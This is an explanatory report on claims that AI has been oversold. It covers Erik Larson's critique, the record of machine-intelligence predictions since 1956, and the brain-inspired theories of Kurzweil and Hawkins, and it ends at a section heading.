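# The case that AI has been oversold: brain-inspired theories, Erik Larson's "myth of artificial intelligence", and the replies

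## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks a person can do. Definitions vary, so a forecast of its arrival means little unless the forecaster defines the term. The search for AGI goes back to a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review in The New Atlantis, quotes the workshop's proposal, which was based on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Since then, scientists and entrepreneurs have promised thinking machines on the basis of theories about the mind and the brain, and critics have replied that the theories yielded less than their authors promised.

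The computer scientist Erik J. Larson made the critics' case at book length in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). On its first page he grants that general AI may be possible, and calls its future a "scientific unknown". But he rejects the belief that it is inevitable and that researchers are already on the path to it. His opponents answer that AI systems have kept improving year after year, and that they keep succeeding at tasks critics once named as barriers.

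### Four claims that people run together

Someone who calls AI oversold may mean any of these:

- Past predictions of general AI failed.
- The theories of mind or brain behind those predictions were wrong.
- Present methods cannot reach general intelligence.
- General AI is not inevitable.

An old forecast by Herbert Simon shows why these claims need to be judged separately. Simon, an economist who was at the Dartmouth workshop, said some years later that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That prediction failed, but the failure does not refute his theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules. He may have been right about the mind and badly wrong about the amount of work needed. If the theory is also wrong, present methods, which do not follow it, might still be adequate to reach general intelligence. If the theory is right, those methods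 might lead to a dead end because today's laboratories have given up his rules. Finally, general AI could be achievable with present methods without being inevitable, since the money might run out or governments might forbid the work.

The claims are related. Larson disputes the claim that continued work on present methods will lead to general AI, which this report calls "the inevitability claim". If those methods cannot produce general AI, the inevitability claim is false. It could also be false even if they can, because there may be no guarantee that anyone will succeed in using them to do so.

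The four claims also call for different evidence. Whether a dated prediction failed can be checked once the date has passed. Whether a theory of the mind was wrong is a question for psychology and neuroscience. The claim that present methods cannot reach general intelligence is the hardest to establish, because one working system would refute it and no list of failures can prove it. A proof would need an argument about what such methods could never do, however far they were developed. To deny that general intelligence is inevitable, a critic only needs to show a serious chance that the work will stall.

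Larson does not always keep to the modest version. In *Growing Up with Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on why he wrote the book, he says that general AI may be possible but that neither machine learning nor the older methods will achieve it. The book's subtitle, *Why Computers Can't Think the Way We Do*, sounds stronger still. A reviewer for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, objects that Larson shows that the kind of reasoning he finds missing would be hard to program, but not that it would be impossible, and suggests that "Don't" would have been better than "Can't". Larson seems to agree about the substance, since he said in an interview for FARSIGHT's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?* that nature had produced general intelligence, so people should eventually be able to do the same.

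### Narrow and general, symbolic and neural

Narrow AI performs one kind of task and does not transfer its skill to others. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, but it could only play Go. Larson's interviewer at FARSIGHT said that a chess master would quickly pick up shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, whereas a program that had learned only chess would have to start from scratch.

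Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, don't fit either term well. A single model can translate a letter, explain a tax rule and write a computer program, whereas AlphaGo can only play Go. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such systems "general-purpose AI", a weaker description than general AI, and adds that AI agents, systems that act with little human oversight, remain prone to basic errors. Whether this breadth is a partial form of general intelligence or a very large stock of narrow skills depends on what intelligence is. Viraj Kulkarni, reviewing the book in The Wire Science's *In Erik Larson's New Book, a Cogent Case Against the Inevitability*, complains that Larson never says what it is.

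The other pair of terms concerns how engineers build a system. Symbolic AI consists of hand-written facts and rules that a program manipulates by logic. It dominated the field's first decades, and its most ambitious product is probably Cyc, an attempt by the Texas company Cycorp to write down common sense. Shepard, Matuszek and colleagues (2005), in *A Knowledge-Based Approach to Network Security*, put its contents at about three million facts and rules relating more than a quarter of a million concepts. These had to include things nobody tells a child, such as that an electronic device, once on, stays on until something interrupts its power.

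A neural network starts from the other end. It is a program made of many simple numerical units, and nobody writes its rules. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a connection strength, or weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and f might be a function that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. One unit can do very little, so engineers arrange many of them in layers, with the outputs of one layer becoming the inputs of the next. "Deep learning" refers to networks with many layers. To train a network, engineers give it an example, measure how far its output is from the correct one, and use a procedure called backpropagation to work out how much each weight contributed to the error. Then they shift every weight slightly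 in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat the process a huge number of times.

According to Larson, symbolic AI relies on deduction, whose conclusions must be true if the premises are, and neural networks rely on induction, which goes from observed cases to a general rule or to further cases. He holds that general intelligence also needs abduction, the step from a puzzling observation to a hypothesis that would explain it.

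### How developers make a language model

A current LLM is a neural network trained in several stages. Laboratories differ in the details and often overlap the stages, but they follow the same outline.

1. Developers collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. They train the network to predict the next token. At each point in the text it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and it incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.5 costs about 0.7 and a p of 0.01 costs about 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. Backpropagation lowers the average penalty. What comes out can continue almost any text plausibly, but is unreliable at following instructions.
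3. People then write model answers for it to imitate, and compare pairs of its own answers and mark the better one. Developers commonly train a second network to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly.
4. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a score and is adjusted to score higher. Developers favour tasks that a computer can grade, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the kind of working that led to successful ones more likely.
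5. Finally, developers connect the model to tools: a search engine, a file system, a program that runs code. The model writes a request, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result comes back as more text for the model to work from.

The design of the network matters too. Larson's *After AI* (2026) gives much of the credit to a mechanism called attention, which Google researchers made the basis of a new design in 2017. Older language networks processed a sentence step by step and often failed to connect words that were far apart. Attention lets a network weigh how all the words in a passage relate to each other at once.

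Critics often describe these systems as only predicting text. In *The Future of Everything Is Lies*, aphyr likens an LLM to the autocomplete on a phone. This is a fair description of the first round of training, and a finished model does still produce its answers token by token. But it leaves out the training on graded tasks, where the score depends on whether the answer is right rather than on whether it resembles something a person wrote. The *International AI Safety Report* links recent gains to "reasoning systems", which spend extra computing power on intermediate steps before answering, and finds the largest improvements in mathematics, coding and science.

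The meaning of "present methods" has therefore changed since Larson's book came out. The language model in the news then was GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on text prediction without the later stages. An argument against systems of that kind does not necessarily apply to a model that has also been trained on graded problems and can run its own code. In Larson's defence, one can reply that learning from scored attempts is still learning from past cases. Penguin Random House's description of his next book, *Augmented Human Intelligence*, attributes most of the leading models to "statistical induction at scale".

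### Brain terms

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, when their combined effect is strong enough, sends an electrical pulse down a long fibre. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and much of learning seems to depend on this. The units and weights of a neural network loosely imitate neurons and synapses, but they leave out a good deal, including the timing of the pulses and nearly all of the chemistry.

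The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, a few millimetres thick in people, and scientists link it with perception, language and planning. A cortical column is a small patch of that sheet, running through its layers, which some theories treat as the neocortex's repeated working unit. If those theories are right, understanding one column may explain how the whole neocortex works. That prospect is the attraction of many brain-inspired approaches, which try to achieve machine intelligence by copying the brain's structure or principles. These approaches range from copying the brain neuron by neuron to borrowing only a general idea.

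### Larson and the people who disagree with him

Larson has worked on both symbolic and statistical AI. He took a first degree in philosophy and mathematics and then a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, according to *Erik J. Larson*, his profile on Academic Influence, a site run by a company he co-founded. His dissertation, *Primary semantic type labeling in monologue discourse using a hierarchical classification approach*, describes a program that reads a monologue and identifies its main events and where they took place. The dissertation presents this task as a simplified version of the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether a questioner can tell its written answers from a person's.

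Larson worked for Cycorp in the early 2000s and co-wrote the 2005 paper on Cyc. He recalls that the company he worked for in 2000 tried and failed to build a search engine from hand-coded knowledge, while Google was succeeding with data. He left in 2001 and turned to machine learning. According to his author's note at American Affairs, *Erik J. Larson*, he later founded two start-ups with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He has therefore built language software using the methods he criticises. His scepticism has also shifted a little. In *After AI*, he concedes a "quantum jump" in what machines can do with language and says that a current model has since answered the hard questions he set in his book, but he complains that none of this taught anyone anything about human intelligence.

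Some critics go much further than he does. The Nation's *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?* traces a humanist tradition from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum to Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden. According to the review, they hold that no machine will ever truly replicate the human mind, because the mind is nothing like a machine. Dignum compares expecting AI to match human intelligence to expecting aeroplanes to lay eggs because they keep getting better at flying. The reviewer thinks LLMs have made parts of her case harder to defend.

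The other side includes both optimists about AI and people who fear it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has predicted for years that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, once said the company aimed to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, then head of Google's AI group in Seattle, argued in 2022 that language models were a major advance towards general AI and that "statistics do amount to understanding", in a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2025). Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking are among those who have feared superintelligent machines. Larson thinks their warnings support the optimists, since both groups expect such machines soon.

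Many AI researchers are more cautious than Kurzweil. They hold the continuity view, that general ability is growing steadily from present methods and their extensions. This view does not require general AI to be inevitable. A researcher can think general AI likely within some number of years and still agree with Larson that nothing guarantees it, so showing that it is not inevitable does little to refute the continuity view. Larson needs the stronger claim that the methods themselves will fall short.

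## Predictions of machine intelligence since 1956 and how they fared

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the workshop's organisers, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), asked for two months and ten men. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in a single summer on at least one of their problems, such as getting machines to use language or form concepts. They thought the main obstacle was that nobody could yet write programs that made full use of the computers, rather than that the computers were slow. If they were right, progress depends only on good ideas, and an early date for machine intelligence looks reasonable.

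The Dartmouth proposal contained the two theories that later researchers fought over. It included the speculation that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules, and the question of how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, a philosopher and his engineer brother, the field then split into one camp that took problem-solving as its model of intelligence and worked with logic, and another that took learning as its model and worked with statistics.

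### Ten years for chess, mathematics, music and psychology

Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell led the logical camp. They held that people solve problems by searching through possible steps, and that a computer can do the same. But the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with each step, a problem researchers call the combinatorial explosion. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so there are roughly 35⁴, or 1.5 million, ways to play the next four moves (counting each side's separately) and 1.8 billion ways to play the next six. Simon and Newell used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide which sequences to examine. Their General Problem Solver compared its current state with the goal, chose an operation that would reduce the difference, and repeated the comparison.

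Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems taken from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reports in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). In a 1957 talk, published the next year, they claimed to have the elements of a theory that also covered intuition and insight. Extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show how their predictions followed from this theory. If executives and composers also think by heuristic search, machines that already search well need only more search of the same kind. Simon, who gave the talk, made four predictions for the next ten years.

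Herbert Simon's first prediction, made in 1957, was that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue fulfilled the prediction by beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second, whereas Simon, Allen Newell and their programmer J. C. Shaw had estimated that a human player considers fewer than a hundred before moving. Its method therefore gives little support to their theory of human thought.

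The next prediction was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. By 1965 one eminent reviewer was praising a geometry program for a proof that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for two thousand years. Dreyfus found that the proof, which shows that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, was credited to Pappus, around 300 AD. In 1996 a program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but people had posed the problem. Language models began to contribute new results only in the 2020s.

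The third prediction was that critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value. Simon could cite a machine at the University of Illinois that composed in the style of Palestrina, and a judge who found the result interesting. He did not say which critics would count, so there is no agreed way to decide whether the prediction came true.

The last prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs. This did not happen, but AI did influence psychology. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy credits AI with persuading psychologists to use models with complex internal data structures, which the behaviourists had ruled out.

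In *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, an email exchange between Rapaport and Simon (1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again for the same reasons. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell spent much of his career on the inflexibilities that kept the early programs from growing into a general theory of the mind.

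### The perceptron, and Minsky's generation

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron was a brain-inspired learning machine. It added up its weighted inputs, output yes if the sum passed a threshold, and adjusted its weights after a mistake. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the New York Times report on a 1958 Navy demonstration of the perceptron. The Navy expected the machine's successors to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce themselves and be conscious. Rosenblatt had a theory of how a machine might learn to recognise patterns from examples, but neither he nor the Navy had a theory of how to get from there to consciousness.

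In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* that single-layer perceptrons could solve only a very limited range of problems. The standard example is answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. With inputs of 0 or 1, weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold t, a perceptron answers yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t. It must answer yes when either input is on alone, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. It must answer no when both are off, so t ≥ 0. Then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, and the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on. No choice of weights avoids this, but adding a second layer of units does, and today's networks have many layers. The proof was sound, but it did not show that neural networks in general had the same limits.

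In 1967, Minsky predicted that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. He was thinking of programs that manipulate symbols. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the period he allowed ended in the 1990s. Mitchell, who finished her doctorate in 1990, recalls being advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications.

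### Adding the knowledge by hand

By the early 1980s many researchers had decided that the early programs lacked knowledge rather than reasoning power. Companies bought expert systems, which stored a specialist's rules for a single field. In 1982 Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would run logical inference quickly and in parallel. The United States responded with a Strategic Computing Initiative. According to Mitchell, all of these systems proved brittle, meaning that they failed in situations their builders had not foreseen. The specialists who wrote the rules relied on much common sense that they never thought to write down.

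In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense. His theory was that common sense is a very large but finite stock of statements, and that a system with enough of them could begin to learn by reading. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take a quarter of a million rules and 350 person-years. By 2005 Cyc was well past that size, but it had not become the general intelligence Lenat hoped for.

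The reviewer at The New Atlantis explains why the estimate may have measured the wrong thing. He could list facts about his coffee mug forever: it would break if he dropped it from the window, it weighs less than Saturn, it played no part in the French Revolution. A larger problem than the list's length is picking out the fact that matters, an ability that a longer list does not supply. When a draught blows through the room, he sees, without going through the other facts, that the mug can hold down his papers.

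### What the critics thought had gone wrong

Dreyfus had made a similar argument in 1965, when the evidence was much thinner. He found that game playing, problem solving and machine translation had each had striking early success on simple tasks, followed by diminishing returns. Pattern recognition, the fourth area he reviewed, had not had even the early success. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Five American agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation and learned mainly that grammar and meaning were harder than expected.

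Dreyfus's explanation starts from how people play chess. A player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece in turn, and only then starts to count out moves. He remains aware of the rest of the board at the edge of his attention, and this makes one area look promising. Dreyfus called this ability fringe consciousness. People can also tell what is essential in a problem from what is incidental, and can leave an ambiguity unresolved until it matters. Programs, he argued, have to make everything explicit. Someone betting on a horse race can usually rely on the horse's age, form and jockey, but the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, or the horse may be allergic to goldenrod. A program that considers every such possibility will never finish, while one that excludes some in advance will sometimes miss the fact that decides the race. By the field's definition of progress,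 Dreyfus wrote, the first man to climb a tree was on his way to the moon. He concluded that success on simple problems was no sign of progress towards hard ones.

In an angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of taking the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. Papert also objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the weak machines of the 1950s, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. By then, a chess program had beaten Dreyfus himself.

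Papert was right about chess. More capacity and better search were enough, and no one has identified any fringe consciousness in the programs. The two men's records are more even on language and perception. Dreyfus was right about the programs he examined, and about their successors for roughly the next two decades. But he also thought that digital computers were probably near their limit, and that real progress would need entirely different machines, with the brain as the only prototype. Neural networks have since made a great deal of progress on ordinary digital hardware. They did so without the explicit lists of facts he had argued against, so his admirers can claim part of the credit for him.

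James Lighthill's criticism had more effect on budgets. Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, spent two months surveying it for Britain's Science Research Council, which published his findings along with several replies. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) sorts the work into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a bridge between them consisting largely of building robots. Lighthill doubted that the bridge justified its cost. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Lighthill report*, he argued that general-purpose methods failed because of the combinatorial explosion, and that programs worked only when somebody supplied detailed rules for the particular problem. He expected researchers to abandon the bridge within 25 years. They had not done so by 1998, so his forecast failed, as Simon's had. British academics and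 funders nevertheless lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", answered that the field had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, since heuristics exist to reduce it. He thought Lighthill had overlooked the field's real subject, the structure of problem-solving itself, whether in brains or machines. But he conceded the point about missed dates and explained how they came about. Every so often, he wrote, somebody invents a general scheme, such as the General Problem Solver, believes that any kind of problem will fit into it, and publishes predictions. The inventors might have met their dates if they had been right about their schemes, but they were mistaken. He asked them to be more guarded in future. McCarthy himself had bet £250 on stronger chess programs by 1978, and he lost.

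In a 1976 critique that Mitchell quotes, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers were fooling themselves with "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names his program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, extends this to the present and counts it among four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. Researchers name their tests after the skills they hope to measure, so a program that beats people on a "reading comprehension" test is reported in headlines as a better reader, though it may have exploited statistical quirks in the questions. Another fallacy, Dreyfus's tree-climber, is to treat any success on a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. People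 also misjudge which tasks are difficult. Seeing, walking and talking feel effortless to them because those abilities evolved over such a long time, so they assume that a machine that can play chess will easily manage the rest. Last, they suppose that intelligence sits entirely in the brain and needs no body or emotions, which seems to imply that a computer with the brain's capacity lacks only the right software.

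Mitchell counted conversation among the hardest things for machines, and language models now converse fluently without a body, which weakens her second and fourth points. Both points still have some support, because building a robot that can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen remains a research problem. Her warning about test names still fully applies. She also expected the cycle of booms and winters to continue, but five years later no winter has come.

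### Studies of the forecasts themselves

People remember these cases because they failed. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, instead analysed a database of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of writing, which was the most common forecast. That range is suspicious because it is soon enough to interest a funder and distant enough that few people will remember to check. The study also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's.

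The second finding rested on an error, which Katja Grace, of the forecasting project AI Impacts, pointed out in 2016. The public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The column that the two men had used for this recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and they agreed that they had made a mistake. The clustering at 15 to 25 years does not depend on that column, but it does depend on who publishes, since people who think machine intelligence is two centuries away have little reason to write about it.

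More recent dates have a mixed record too. Carmakers promised self-driving cars for 2020, and the neuroscientist Henry Markram said in 2009 that he could simulate a human brain within ten years. But some forecasters are now accused of the opposite error, predicting dates that are too late. The usual example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for the funder Open Philanthropy. She used the brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and estimated that somebody could afford it around 2050. That date depends heavily on how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one participant argues that she set this rate far too low because only one study of it existed at the time. Another suspects that she started with a respectable-looking date and chose the parameters to fit. He notes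 that when she later brought her date forward, she listed about five reasons, and simply correcting that rate was not among them.

It is too early to call her date of 2050 wrong, but critics can already check the rate used in the forecast.

Forecasts of test scores can be checked sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts alongside "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. For 2026, the median expert expected a top score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, the hardest tier of a test made from competitive programming problems. Systems have reached 33% on one of its problem sets. The Institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. One problem set is weak evidence for a general rule, and Mitchell's point about tests also applies here. Still, the forecast was clearly too low, while the field's history would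 lead people to expect forecasts that are too high.

The same panel puts general AI a long way off. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. General AI here means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates are conditional on general AI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gives an 80% chance. The experts' two medians together suggest roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so their unconditional median is later.

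The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects much faster progress. Its scenario *AI 2027* (2025) has a "superhuman coder" arriving in 2027, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The group chose 2027 as the single most likely year, not as its median, which in forecasts of this kind usually falls later because many things can cause delays. A superhuman coder would also meet only a small part of the Institute's definition, which covers lawyers and accountants as well, so both forecasts could be right about coding. They differ on what happens next. In the scenario, automated programmers speed up AI research so much that machines overtake people at everything else within about a year.

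### What a failed date can prove

A missed date does not by itself refute the theory behind a forecast, as Simon's twenty-year forecast showed, so a critic needs to know what went wrong in each case. McCarthy could blame the theory behind the General Problem Solver because researchers had tried to fit other problems into it and had got stuck. Simon's chess forecast was wrong mainly about the amount of computing. To use an old failure against today's methods, a critic has to show that they share the part that failed. That is hard to do when the fault lay in hand-written rules, since language models do not depend on them.

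The record is better evidence about forecasters than about machine intelligence. Conversable Economist draws the modest lesson from Simon's talk that those with the most expertise and imagination may be so excited by their advances that they understate the difficulties. That is a good reason to discount a confident near-term prediction from someone who has just had a success. The record also counts against the inevitability claim, because most of these forecasters believed they were already on the right path too.

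One crude way to decide how far to discount new predictions is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each decade as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n failures and no successes, it gives the next trial a chance of 1/(n + 2). Seven decades have passed since Dartmouth, so the next one gets 1/9, or about 11%. But computers are vastly more powerful than in 1956, and the methods have changed more than once, so the rule leaves out most of what the two sides are arguing about. It would also have done badly on chess. By early 1997, predictions that a machine would beat the world champion had been failing for forty years, but Kasparov lost to a computer that May.

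## Theories that derive general intelligence from the neocortex

Frank Rosenblatt could explain how a machine might learn to recognise patterns, but not how it would get from there to thought. Ray Kurzweil and Jeff Hawkins believe the explanation lies in the neocortex. They think all of it uses the same procedure, whether for sight, touch, language or planning, so engineers who work out the procedure can build an intelligent machine by repeating it.

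The idea goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who noticed that the neocortex looks similar from one area to the next. He proposed that mammals owe their intelligence to many copies of a single unit, the cortical column. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) puts a column's diameter at about 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres. All the neurons in a column respond to the same small patch of skin or retina.

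Some experiments support Mountcastle. Researchers at MIT rerouted signals from the eyes of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and neurons there began to respond much as neurons in visual areas do. In people who have been blind from an early age, areas that normally handle sight become active when they read Braille. The function of a patch of cortex therefore seems to depend largely on its input. But these findings don't show what the patch does with that input, and Kurzweil and Hawkins disagree about this.

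### Kurzweil's pattern recognisers

Kurzweil built reading machines and speech-recognition software before he became known for his forecasts. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he argues that the neocortex consists of about 300 million pattern recognisers, each made of about 100 neurons. He reaches that total by assuming half a million columns of about 60,000 neurons each, which gives 600 recognisers per column. The figure of 100 neurons is a guess. To support it, he cites Henry Markram, who wanted to simulate the brain neuron by neuron and found that cortical neurons form clusters of a few dozen with similar wiring. This repeated wiring doesn't show that each cluster recognises a pattern.

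A recogniser takes its inputs from recognisers below it and has one output. It stores how important each input is, how large that input should be (how long a vowel should last, for example) and how much the size may vary. It activates its output when the combined evidence passes a threshold, meaning that its pattern is probably present, so it can tolerate a missing piece.

Kurzweil's example is the printed word APPLE. The lowest recognisers respond to strokes, and two slanting lines with a crossbar between them activate a recogniser for the letter A. The letter recognisers send their output to a recogniser for the whole word. Once the word recogniser has received A, P, P and L, it sends a signal back down to the recogniser for E. This signal lowers the E recogniser's threshold, so that it responds even to a smudge that would otherwise be too faint. Signals from above can also suppress a recogniser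 whose pattern is unlikely. The word recogniser then sends its output up to recognisers for the fruit, which also receive signals from its taste, its smell and the sound of its name. Kurzweil extends the hierarchy to recognisers for irony and beauty, and he holds that every level works the same way as the one that detects strokes.

He based the theory on a technique from his own speech software, the hierarchical hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model treats what it observes, such as measurements of a sound wave, as the product of a sequence of states that it cannot observe, such as speech sounds. It has one set of probabilities for which state follows which, and another for what each state is likely to produce:

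P(states and observations) = the product, over all steps t, of P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) × P(oₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the hidden state at step t and oₜ is the observation, and the program looks for the sequence of states that makes the product largest. Suppose the shape of a smudged last letter favours F over E by two to one, but E is a hundred times as likely as F after APPL. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of fifty to one for E. In a hierarchical model, a state can contain a model of its own, as a word contains letters and a letter contains strokes. Kurzweil's company tuned some features of its models with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the variants that perform best. He concluded that the brain had evolved to use much the same mathematics.

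That is a weak inference, because a program can succeed at a task by a method that people don't use, as Deep Blue did at chess. Speech researchers have also since replaced hidden Markov models with neural networks. Kurzweil joined Google in 2012 to work on language, and his team helped build the feature that suggests short replies in Gmail. The software was useful but far from the digital neocortex he had described, which engineers could enlarge well beyond 300 million recognisers. His confidence about dates rests on a separate argument about computing power. In Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Larson's book, the mathematician William Dembski recalls Kurzweil arguing that Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, guarantees enough computation to simulate a brain.

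### Hawkins on memory and prediction

Hawkins invented the PalmPilot, a pocket computer of the 1990s, and used the freedom it gave him to study the brain. *On Intelligence* (2004), which he wrote with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee, presents what he calls the memory-prediction framework. In this account, the brain mostly recalls answers, whereas a computer would calculate them. The brain stores sequences of patterns and can retrieve a whole sequence from a fragment, as when a few notes bring back a song. It arranges these memories in a hierarchy and stores them in a form that lets it recognize a thing even when its size or angle changes.

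The neocortex uses stored memories to predict what the senses will report next. If somebody moved your front-door handle by a few centimetres while you were out, you would notice as soon as you reached for it. You wouldn't need to check a list of the door's properties, like the ones Cyc's staff were writing, because your hand would feel something your memory hadn't predicted. Higher regions of the cortex send predictions down to lower regions, which send back up whatever the predictions missed.

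Hawkins drew the conclusion that "we can build intelligent machines", and in 2005 he announced a company, Numenta, to do it. Numenta's method, hierarchical temporal memory, went through several versions. In the best known, a small group of cells represents each input, and which cell in the group becomes active depends on what came before. The B in A-B-C therefore activates different cells from the B in X-B-Y, and the network can predict C in one case and Y in the other. Only about 2% of the groups are active at a time. When the next input arrives, the network measures its surprise:

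anomaly score = 1 − (active groups it predicted ÷ all active groups)

If 40 groups become active and the network had predicted 30 of them, the score is 0.25.

Numenta turned this into a product called Grok, which monitored computer servers for unusual behaviour. In 2015 the company published a benchmark for the task, using data streams with the anomalies marked, and its own detector came first among those it compared. An independent test would have been more convincing, because Numenta had designed both the benchmark and its scoring. Even a perfect detector of odd server readings would be narrow AI. Numenta later sold improvements to conventional neural networks, the kind of system Hawkins had hoped to replace. It made them run faster by borrowing another feature of the cortex, where only a small share of neurons is active at any moment.

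### Recognising a cup by touch

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins greatly expanded the role of the single column, proposing that each one learns models of complete objects, although it senses only a tiny part of an object at any moment. To do this, a column must represent which part of the object its patch of skin or retina is sensing. Hawkins suggests that columns contain something like grid cells. These neurons, first found in another part of the brain, track an animal's position in its surroundings. A column would use its version to track a fingertip's position on a cup within a reference frame, a set of coordinates attached to the cup.

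A person reaching into a dark cupboard with one finger touches a smooth, curved surface, which could belong to a cup, a bowl or a tin. According to Hawkins and colleagues, one layer of the column represents the feature and a deeper layer represents its location. Connections that the column formed when it learned the object link the two. When the finger slides sideways, the column uses the movement to work out the new location on each candidate object, much as a sailor without landmarks works out a position from speed and heading. If the object is a tin, the finger should feel more smooth wall there. It meets a handle instead, which rules out the tin and the bowl. A third layer, which has stayed constant while the features and locations changed, now represents the cup.

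The process is faster with a whole hand. One finger's column may have narrowed the object to a cup or a bowl, and another's to a cup or a jug. Connections between the columns let them settle on the cup, the only object that fits both, in a process Hawkins calls voting. Columns that serve sight can vote too, so a glimpse of the cup makes it easier to identify by touch. The theory is named for the thousands of columns that each hold their own model of the cup.

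In Kurzweil's hierarchy, recognisers near the bottom detect only strokes. Hawkins's columns recognise whole objects at every level, which leaves open what the levels are for. According to the 2025 paper, revised in August 2026, they represent how objects contain other objects. When someone looks at a cup with a logo, a lower column represents the logo and a higher one the cup. The brain learns the connection between them one location at a time, so it can handle a logo that bends in the middle or gets larger towards one end. The paper also proposes that the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that passes signals from the senses to the cortex, rotates those signals to match the stored model, so that a line of text still reads normally when you tilt your head.

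The biological evidence is consistent with these proposals but doesn't prove them. Experimenters have found neurons in the first visual area of monkeys whose response to an edge stayed the same when they tilted the animal. Others have decoded complex objects from activity in that area and its neighbours, as the theory predicts, but many neuroscientists think those signals are feedback from higher regions. The theory also makes testable predictions. For example, certain neurons respond to the border of an object at a particular place, and they should keep responding to the same part of a familiar object after it is rotated. An existing experiment suggests that they do, but it used squares, which look the same after a quarter turn.

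### What Monty can do

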